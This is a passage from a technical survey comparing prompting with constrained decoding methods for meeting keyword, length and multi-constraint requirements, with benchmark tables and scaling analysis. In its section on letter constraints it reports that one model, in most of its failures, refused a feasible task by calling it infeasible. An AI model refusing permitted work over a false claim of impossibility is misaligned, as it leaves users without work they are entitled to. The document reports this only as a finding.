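GPT-2 can't follow instructions, so none of these results shows whether a user could get the words just by asking for them. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) tested this on models with about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow requests. They compared plain instructions with FUDGE, A\*esque, DExperts and Air-Decoding.

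Prompting outscored the decoding methods on most tasks. When Mistral's instruction-tuned model had to continue a text without toxicity, people rated the prompted outputs 7.86 out of 10 for meeting the requirement, compared with 7.48 for A\*esque and 7.35 for FUDGE. Continuations written by one of the researchers scored 7.92. For staying on the topic of world news, prompting scored 7.89 and the best decoding method 7.21. The gap was smallest for sensational writing, where prompting scored 7.20 and FUDGE 7.18.

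Requirements on length gave a more mixed picture. These are the shares of outputs that met each requirement on one set of prompts:

| Requirement | Prompting | A\*esque |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 words | 72% | 5% |
| Exactly 5 words | 12% | 3% |
| Exactly 10 words | 14% | 9% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 92% | 100% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 88% | 96% |

Ashok and Póczos also report that no method produced exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, and that every method avoided pronouns every time. A checker that always counted zero would give the same results, so the checker was probably faulty.

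The study is good evidence that prompting beats the older guides on tone and topic. It is weaker evidence on hard constraints, because it includes no task with required words and tests neither NADO nor a surrogate. Its version of A\*esque keeps the look-ahead but samples one token at a time, as FUDGE does, instead of using the original beam search. The study also doesn't test a prompt combined with a decoding method, as most people would now use them.

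### Ctrl-G against GPT-4

In the same year, Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for required phrases and lengths. They applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, a version of Llama 2, and gave GPT-4 the constraints in its prompt. Both models had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, using one to three given phrases, keeping to a range of word counts, or both. The test had 800 requests, 100 for each combination of task and constraints. Three people rated the quality of each output from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints.

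| Task and system | Quality | Constraints met | Constraints met and quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuation, Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Insertion, GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Insertion, Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often broke the constraints. With only a prompt, TULU2-7B met a phrase and a length constraint together in 1% of continuations, so a model of that size depended almost entirely on decoding to meet both. Zhang and colleagues say that GPT-4's quality falls as constraints become more complex while Ctrl-G's holds steady. That is true for insertion, where adding both constraints lowered GPT-4's score by 0.69 points and Ctrl-G's by 0.18. For continuation, the drops were almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.17.

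The GPT-4 baseline was weaker than it needed to be. For each request, Zhang and colleagues kept the most probable of GPT-4's 128 outputs, whether or not it met the constraints. A short program could have discarded the invalid outputs first. Even if only 2% of the outputs for a request are valid, 128 samples will include at least one valid output 92% of the time. With this filter, GPT-4 would probably have met the constraints much closer to 100% of the time, without generating any more outputs.

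### Many instructions at once

Newer models follow a few simple instructions far more reliably than older models. When Collura and colleagues tested whether models could include required words in a fixed order, the reasoning model o1 succeeded 99.8% of the time with only a prompt. Benchmarks since 2025 therefore use more instructions.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) attached one to ten instructions to each of 216 writing tasks and tested ten models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The instructions covered keywords, length, format, letter case, punctuation and how the text starts or ends. One program selected only compatible instructions, and another checked the outputs. Every model's success rate fell as the number of instructions grew.

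In one of their comparisons, 57.4% of outputs followed all of five instructions and 21.3% followed all of ten. Much of this drop comes from having twice as many instructions to follow. If each instruction were as easy to follow among ten as among five, and misses were independent, the success rate would be $0.574^2$, or 33%. The actual rate is 12 points lower, which suggests that the instructions interfere with one another. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, identify one source of interference. As instructions are added, more of them are hard to satisfy together, even when no two are strictly incompatible.

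*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes IFScale (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), a benchmark that resembles CommonGen on a much larger scale. A model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. With 500 given words, the best of 20 models reached 68% coverage, so its typical report left out about 160 of them. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4o declined from the start.

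*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested newer models on essays with 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a range for the word count, a given first word, a given closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that met every rule, with 160 essays per cell.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
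|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no essay from any model passed. More rules mean more chances to miss one, but that explains only part of the failure. If Claude Sonnet 5 missed each rule independently at the rate it did with ten rules, 77% of its essays would still pass with 40 rules and 60% with 80.

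Eliav also checked the five permanent rules separately and found the same collapse by 80 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 met all five at least 93.8% of the time when there were ten rules in total, so they are not hard on their own. The most likely cause is the word count, since an essay with dozens of required words tends to run long. If so, the zeros reflect a conflict between length and content more than an inability to keep track of 80 rules. The models were also mid-sized, and Eliav ran both Qwen models with reasoning switched off, so the strongest current models may be able to handle more rules.

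It is harder to count how often models follow rules from real applications. *AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions written for AI agents, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Kutomanov reports that the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the conversations in the AdvancedIF benchmark, which have up to 20 criteria each. A language model judged those results, and such judges can pass outputs that break the rules. Harada and colleagues' program found a success rate of 21.3% for outputs with ten instructions, but GPT-4o reported 65.7% when judging the same outputs.

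### Constraints that prompted models still miss

Strong models now easily avoid a few banned words but often miss a numerical target. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested seven models on both kinds of constraint. In its tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided given keywords 99.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99.9%. They hit a target band for reading ease, a score based on sentence length and syllables, only 60.2% and 54.0% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did better on reading ease, at 80.5%, and much worse on keywords, at 80.9%.

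Language models have difficulty producing exact counts partly because they don't have a general way of counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 counted the items in a list correctly up to about 317, apart from a few slips, and failed soon after. Another leading model counted copies of the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. In these tests the models counted items in a list they were given, but a model writing to an exact length has to keep a similar count of its own output.

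Models also sometimes fail to meet constraints on letters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) sorts 5,267 failed attempts by 15 models to write without a given letter. DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for 628 of them, and 566 of those used the letter in the text itself. GPT-5.5 had 58 failures, and in 50 of them it refused, calling the task infeasible. Claude 4.7 Opus had 146, including 46 where it used the forbidden letter while restating the rule. Masking would prevent all the genuine violations, since a program only has to block the tokens that contain the letter.

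The position of a requirement also affects compliance. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to meet format requirements while solving another task. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements on the end of the answer, and hardly at all for bans. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%, so it's worth trying before changing the decoding. Compliance also falls over long conversations. In SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, it fell from the first turn to the last by more than 11% for a single constraint and by more than 38% for several at once.

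For tone, the remaining difficulty is combining requirements. *From Instruction to Output* (Zaib and Alhazmi, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that when a prompt asks for a certain formality, sentiment and persona together, the output often meets one requirement at the expense of the others.

### Prompting and constrained decoding on the same task

Few studies compare the two approaches on recent models. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares them using the game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using it or any word on a list. Gemma-3-4B followed the rules 34.0% of the time with no control and 91.2% with a prompt. Two versions of constrained decoding raised this to 98.5% and 96.4%. Changing the model's internal representations instead reached only 55.7%.

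With the larger gpt-oss-20b, the order was reversed. Prompting with reasoning succeeded 97.4% of the time, while the two versions of constrained decoding succeeded 92.3% and 87.1% of the time. Almost all the failures under constrained decoding were leaks of the target word, so the program evidently didn't block every way of writing it. With prompting, the model could follow the aim of the game, whereas the decoder enforced only the rules someone had coded. Using both would combine their strengths, as long as the mask doesn't force the model into awkward wording.

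### Checking the answer and trying again

A user who can check the output with a program can retry when it fails. With ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate of 93.8% would rise to 99.6% with one retry, if the attempts are independent. With 40 rules, the model would need about four attempts on average. With 80 rules, none of its 160 essays passed, so retrying is no longer practical.

Asking the model to revise a failed answer uses more information than starting over. Revision is useful, but it is far from guaranteeing compliance. Elder and colleagues improved compliance by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten by revising answers after generation.

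Revision does not reliably produce exact lengths. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) tests models that revise a text after receiving exact feedback on its errors. Even with this feedback, 4,622 runs by locally hosted models and 650 by models accessed through an API failed when the target combined an exact word count with required words. An automaton can count words without error, so a method such as Ctrl-G meets this kind of target on the first attempt.

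## What happens as the number of constraints grows

Every added constraint leaves fewer valid outputs for a method to find. Prompted models keep their computation fixed and fail more often as constraints are added, as the essays with 80 rules showed. Some decoding methods do the same, while others do more computation for each output. The kind of constraint matters as much as the number.

### Beam search

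The beam methods differ in how many groups they sort partial outputs into. When the output must contain $k$ words of one token each, in any order, constrained beam search needs $2^k$ beams and grid beam search needs $k+1$. Dynamic beam allocation divides a single beam of fixed size among $k+1$ groups, and NeuroLogic divides a single fixed-size beam among up to $2^k$ groups.

The table assumes five places in each beam for the first two methods and 20 places in total for the other two.

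| Required words | Constrained beam search: texts kept | Grid beam search: texts kept | Dynamic allocation: places per group | NeuroLogic: possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 160 | 30 | 3.3 | 32 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 55 | 1.8 | 1,024 |

The base model has to process every text in the beam at every step, so going from three words to ten multiplies the computation by 128 for constrained beam search and by less than three for grid beam search. The computation for the other two methods barely changes.

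The methods that use less computation do so by making more texts compete for each place. A text can contain exactly five of ten required words in 252 ways, and in grid beam search all of these combinations compete for the same five places. Dynamic allocation gives them about two places. NeuroLogic never has all 1,024 groups at once, because a text can complete only one word at a time, but it can still have many more groups than places. It drops the less probable texts, including those that already contain the rarest words.

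A narrow beam can also run out of valid options. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (Patel and Damiano, 2026) compares a constrained beam of limited width with an exact search, using the same neural scores for both. The tasks involve labelling sequences, such as the parts of a gene, rather than writing text. Exact search was more accurate on one of three tasks and about equal on the other two. On the gene task, its main advantage was that it always returned a valid labelling.

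### Look-ahead

A greedy look-ahead generates the same continuation no matter how many required words are missing. The program can read the probability of each single-token word from that continuation, so extra words add little computation. The score's weakness is that it credits only one missing phrase at a time.

Suppose five words are missing. After candidate A, one has a 0.5 probability of appearing within the look-ahead, and the other four have 0.01 each. After candidate B, all five have 0.3. NeuroLogic A\*esque ranks A above B because 0.5 is the highest single value. If the words are independent, the chance of getting all five within the look-ahead is about 0.0024 after B and 0.000000005 after A.

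The search can partly recover from such choices because it drops each word from the list once it appears, then looks for the next. This works well when the words fit together in almost any order, but badly when an early choice leaves no natural place for a later word.

Lu and colleagues broke down one of their results by number of constraints. They translated 414 English sentences into German, and each translation had to use specific terms from a European Union terminology database. Term use is the share of required terms that appeared in the translations.

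| Terms per sentence | Sentences | Beam search | NeuroLogic | NeuroLogic A\*esque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 378 | 79.6% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Two or more | 36 | 85.0% | 93.7% | 96.5% |

They conclude that look-ahead helps most when a sentence has several terms. The results support this, but 36 sentences are too few to establish it. If most of them have two terms, the 2.8-point gap between the last two methods is a difference of only about two terms. Plain beam search also did better on these sentences than on those with one term, so their terms were probably easier to include.

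Term use also measures coverage, which can rise while the success rate falls. With one term per sentence the two are equal, so A\*esque's success rate was 95.8%. With two terms, its coverage of 96.5% means a success rate between 93.0% and 96.5%, or about 93% if misses are independent. It may therefore have fallen slightly. The success rate of NeuroLogic without look-ahead did fall, from 95.2% to at most 93.7%.

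### Guides and the shortage of positive examples

A guide such as NADO needs some training samples that pass the check. If each constraint holds in 20% of samples and the constraints are independent, the share that meets all of them shrinks quickly:

| Constraints | Samples that meet all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10 | 1 in 9.8 million |

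With five constraints, engineers would need about 31,000 samples to get ten positive examples. Meng and colleagues drew only 32 samples for each list of keywords.

The proposed remedy, importance sampling with a partly trained guide, works only if that guide is already fairly good. Suppose the guide doubles the rate at which samples meet each constraint, from 20% to 40%. With five constraints, 1 sample in 98 succeeds, which is enough to learn from. With ten, only about 1 in 9,500 does. For a quarter of the samples to succeed, the guide would have to meet each of five constraints 76% of the time, or each of ten constraints 87% of the time.

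The reweighting that corrects for the rough guide can also become unstable. Five words can appear in 120 orders, and the rough guide may have learned only a few of them. If the base model would write some other order 100 times as often as the rough guide does, texts with that order rarely appear in the samples, but each one counts 100 times. The training loss is still correct on average, but it varies widely between batches because most contain none of these texts and a few give them very large weight. Ten words can appear in 3.6 million orders, so the rough guide is likely to miss many more.

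The warm-up that produces the rough guide also needs texts known to meet the constraints. For two of their tests, Meng and colleagues took real Yelp reviews and news texts and picked random words from each text as its keywords, so every text met its own constraint. This method works for keywords, but it can't supply texts for a combination of requirements that no existing collection meets.

The next table gives coverage for base models that were never given the keywords. The Yelp and news tests also required the keywords to appear in a specified order and exact form.

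| Test | Keywords | Base model | After the warm-up | Fully trained NADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen | 3 to 5 | 8.5% | 79.7% | 96.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 7 | 5.4% | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| News | 4 | 0.9% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

At 0.9% coverage, all four news keywords would appear together in about one sample in 150 million if they appeared independently. Words from the same article tend to occur together, so the true rate is probably higher. But 32 samples would still almost never include a success, so NADO would have had almost nothing to learn from without the warm-up.

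The news test has three fewer keywords than the Yelp test but lower coverage, so the rarity of the words can matter more than their number. If misses are independent, the chance of including every keyword is about 73% in both tests, compared with 85% for four CommonGen concepts.

Positive examples are much more common when the base model already tries to meet the constraint. The base model trained with keywords reached 87.0% coverage on CommonGen, so more than half of its unguided sentences would probably contain all the concepts when given four. With this model, the warm-up was unnecessary and lowered NADO's coverage on all three tests, for example from 96.7% to 92.8% on Yelp. Stating the constraints in a current model's prompt can have a similar effect.

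### Multiplying separate guides

Another way to avoid the shortage of positive examples is to train one guide per constraint. Then 20% of each guide's training examples are positive, however many constraints there are, and the program multiplies the guides' estimates during generation. For soft attributes, this is often the only option because few sentences have labels for several attributes at once, as *MacLaSa* (2023) points out.

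As with FUDGE's poetry guides, this treats the constraints as independent given the text so far. The exact rule for two constraints is

$$p(\alpha_1 \text{ and } \alpha_2 \mid x_{\le t}) = p(\alpha_1 \mid x_{\le t})\; p(\alpha_2 \mid x_{\le t}, \alpha_1)$$

A separately trained guide uses $p(\alpha_2 \mid x_{\le t})$ for the last factor, so it ignores how the first constraint affects the second. Suppose a story must mention both snow and a camel, and the next word is either "winter" or "Mongolia". Bactrian camels live through snowy winters in Mongolia.

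| Next word | Chance of snow | Chance of a camel | Product | True chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mongolia | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

If the base model gives both words the same probability, multiplying the guides gives "winter" a probability of 56%, while the correct distribution gives "Mongolia" 91%. Both guides are exact here, so training either one better would not help.

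For required words, this error disappears as the text progresses. Once "snow" has appeared, its guide outputs 1 for every candidate, and the camel guide alone gives the right answer. The risk is in the early choices, when several required words are still missing. Attributes such as tone remain undecided until the text ends, so their guides can interfere with each other throughout.

*Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2026) makes a similar assumption for images, that the conditions are independent given the output. For yes-or-no constraints, this is true of any finished output, because the output determines whether each constraint holds. The assumption is an approximation only while the output is incomplete.

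Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, prove that multiplication is exact under one set of conditions. They combine a base model $p_b$ with specialised models $p_1, \dots, p_k$ by the rule

$$\hat{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p_b(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_i(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_b(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

In the simplest example, the base model copies a string of letters, one specialised model also changes every A to B, and another changes every C to D. At most one specialised model differs from the base model at any position, so the other ratios are all 1 and the combined model makes both changes correctly. The theorem requires this kind of separation, where each model acts on its own part of the output. It doesn't cover the snow and camels example, because both constraints depend on the choice of setting.

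*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) reports that every method tested was worse at controlling soft attributes when it had to control sentiment, topic and toxicity together. Scores fell by at least 6.3% for sentiment and 5.1% for topic, and GeDi's text also became less fluent. Toxicity control barely worsened, since avoiding toxic language is compatible with most topics and sentiments.

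*A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2022) traces the problem to interference between the separate controls. Averaging the typical text for each attribute can give a point where few texts have all the attributes, so the paper instead searches for the region where they overlap.

Multiplying guides can still work when constraints conflict strongly. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) tests two conditions on small images, one on red pixels and one on low colour saturation. About a quarter of the training images meet each condition, so 6.69% would meet both if the conditions were independent, but only 1.28% do. Adding the log-probabilities of two separately trained guides raised the share of generated images that met both conditions from 0.5% to 83.4%.

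That result required a guidance strength of 10, far above the 1 that an exact guide would need. At a strength of 2, only 30.4% of the images met both conditions. The images were closest to real ones at a strength of 5, where 62.5% met both, and became less realistic at higher strengths. Strong guidance can therefore compensate for the wrong formula, but with some loss of image quality. The paper warns that one pair of constraints doesn't show that arbitrary constraints combine.

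### Rewards with adjustable weights

Reward guides are easier to combine, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the expected values of two rewards, the expected value of their weighted sum is

$$V(x_{\le t}) = w_1 V_1(x_{\le t}) + w_2 V_2(x_{\le t})$$

Adding two accurate guides gives the same result as training a single guide on the combined reward, even if the rewards are closely related, and the user can change the weights for every request. Adding guides works for the simpler rule that exponentiates the average reward, but not for the exact target, which depends on how the rewards interact.

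Mudgal and colleagues combined a guide for helpfulness and harmlessness with one for length. The first guide alone made replies longer, so the researchers gave length a negative weight. This kept replies at their original length but lowered the win rate against the base model.

A weighted sum doesn't require every reward to be high. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness beats one that scores 0.5 on both. A user who needs a minimum on each has to find suitable weights, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of rewards. Trying five weights per reward takes 25 tests for two rewards and 3,125 for five. These tests need no training, but each one requires generating and checking a set of outputs.

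### Surrogates and words in any order

A surrogate accepts new constraints without training, so a shortage of positive examples doesn't affect it. It also treats a combination of constraints as a single constraint, so it doesn't assume they are independent. The difficulty is the size of the automaton, because the backward calculation needs a value for every state.

For $k$ words in any order, every automaton needs at least $2^k$ states. To prove this, take any subset $S$ of the words. Let $u_S$ be a text that lists the words in $S$, and let $v_S$ be a text that lists the others. The automaton accepts $u_S$ followed by $v_S$, because the combined text contains every word. Let $q_S$ be the state that an accepting path for this text reaches after $u_S$.

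Now suppose two different subsets $S$ and $T$ lead to the same state. The automaton can accept either ending from there, so it accepts both $u_S v_T$ and $u_T v_S$. But some word belongs to only one of the subsets. If the word is in $T$ but not in $S$, it is missing from $u_S v_T$. If it is in $S$ but not in $T$, it is missing from $u_T v_S$. Either way, the automaton accepts an invalid text, so each of the $2^k$ subsets needs its own state. The proof doesn't assume that the automaton is deterministic, so the result also holds for nondeterministic automata.

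Words in a fixed order are much easier to handle, because the automaton only has to record how many have appeared. Zhang and colleagues build the automaton for unordered words by intersecting one automaton per word, which multiplies their sizes. For ordered words, they join the automata end to end, which only adds the sizes. Ctrl-G's time per token is proportional to the number of transitions in the automaton, so the table also includes transition counts. The table assumes that each word is a single token.

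| Required words | Any order: states | Any order: transitions | Fixed order: states | Fixed order: transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 112 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6,144 | 11 | 21 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 11.5 million | 21 | 41 |

Real automata are larger because they also track partly written words. GPT-2 splits "frisbee" into three tokens, for example, and CommonGen accepts several forms of each concept. Fixing the order of ten words in advance makes the automaton almost 300 times smaller, though that order may not suit the text.

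Plain masking avoids this growth because it can track each word separately, updating ten yes-or-no records for ten words. A surrogate has to provide the chance of success from each of the 1,024 possible combinations of those records.

Patel and Damiano list how many states other kinds of constraint on label sequences need. A rule that one label must appear before another needs two states, and a minimum of $K$ visits to a group of labels needs $K+1$. A rule that no label may repeat needs a state for every subset of labels. When several rules apply at once, the standard construction multiplies their numbers of states, so ten rules with two states each could need 1,024.

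Nondeterminism does help when the constraint offers alternatives. Dang and colleagues give the example of a function whose numeric arguments $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are all optional, as long as the call includes at least one matching pair, such as $x_3$ and $y_3$. A deterministic automaton has to track which $x$ values have appeared, since the matching $y$ value for any of them could still follow, and the number of possible sets doubles with each pair. A nondeterministic automaton can check each pair on a separate path that doesn't track the others, so its size grows linearly.

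The saving is smaller in practice for their SQL grammar. Its character-level automaton has about 8,000 states in the nondeterministic version and about 57,000 in the deterministic one. Size matters even more with their method than with Ctrl-G, because part of the computation per step grows with the square of the number of transitions.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on longer lists of required words with CommonGen+, which they built by taking 100 five-concept CommonGen examples and adding words from the sentences people had written for them. Ctrl-G included every word each time, as its method guarantees, and they report that sentence quality stayed high as the lists grew. The added words came from descriptions of the same scene, so they fitted together, and a list of unrelated words would be a harder test of quality.

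### Run times for three, four and five concepts

In theory, the computation needed by GeLaTo, Ctrl-G's predecessor, also doubles with each required word. In the GeLaTo paper, Zhang and colleagues timed it against NeuroLogic A\*esque on 100 CommonGen examples for each number of concepts. The "untuned" base model was trained on CommonGen's style without the keywords, and the "tuned" one was trained to use them. The table gives seconds per sentence, with beam widths in brackets.

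| Base model and method | 3 concepts | 4 concepts | 5 concepts | Growth from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, A\*esque | 472.9 | 542.5 | 613.9 | 1.3× |
| Untuned, GeLaTo (16) | 13.5 | 21.9 | 39.3 | 2.9× |
| Untuned, GeLaTo (128) | 69.8 | 97.9 | 143.0 | 2.0× |
| Tuned, A\*esque | 8.5 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 1.3× |
| Tuned, plain beam search (16) | 5.8 | 13.0 | 29.3 | 5.1× |
| Tuned, GeLaTo (16) | 11.1 | 22.0 | 41.6 | 3.7× |
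| Tuned, GeLaTo (128) | 49.8 | 88.7 | 127.6 | 2.6× |

As concepts were added, A\*esque's search slowed down less than GeLaTo's surrogate with both the untuned and the tuned model. With the untuned model, GeLaTo with 16 beams was 35 times as fast as A\*esque for three concepts but only 16 times as fast for five. With the tuned model, A\*esque was faster throughout, and its lead grew from 1.3 times to 3.6 times.

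The times for plain beam search are a reason for caution. It took five times as long with five concepts as with three, although it uses the concepts only as part of the prompt, and slightly longer sentences can't account for that. With four and five concepts, A\*esque also appears faster than plain beam search on the same model, even though it adds look-ahead to an ordinary beam search. The two programs must have differed in beam width or efficiency, so the absolute times for the tuned model are not a fair comparison.

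Subtracting the time for plain beam search better estimates how much time GeLaTo's constraint adds. For three, four and five concepts, it added 5.3, 9.0 and 12.3 seconds with 16 beams, and 40.4, 67.6 and 93.9 seconds with 128 beams. In both cases the added time grew 2.3-fold from three to five concepts, less than the fourfold growth expected if it doubled with each concept. This is probably because the GPU could do much of the extra work in parallel, which would help less once the automaton became too large for the GPU to handle that way. Even by this estimate, GeLaTo's time grew faster than A\*esque's.

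These results weaken the claim that search scales worse, at least as the number of constraints grows. The Ctrl-G paper bases that claim on the number of possible texts, which grows exponentially with length. But beam search keeps only a fixed number of them, so its computation per token doesn't grow exponentially. The beam does cover a smaller share of the possible texts as length increases, and it may miss the valid ones.

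With the untuned model, each extra concept added about 70 seconds to A\*esque's time and multiplied the time of GeLaTo with 16 beams by 1.7. If these trends continued, A\*esque would become faster at about 12 concepts, or at about ten if GeLaTo's time doubled with each concept instead. Three measurements are a weak basis for this projection, which compares only speed. A\*esque would have more chances to miss a concept as the number grew, while GeLaTo would still include them all.
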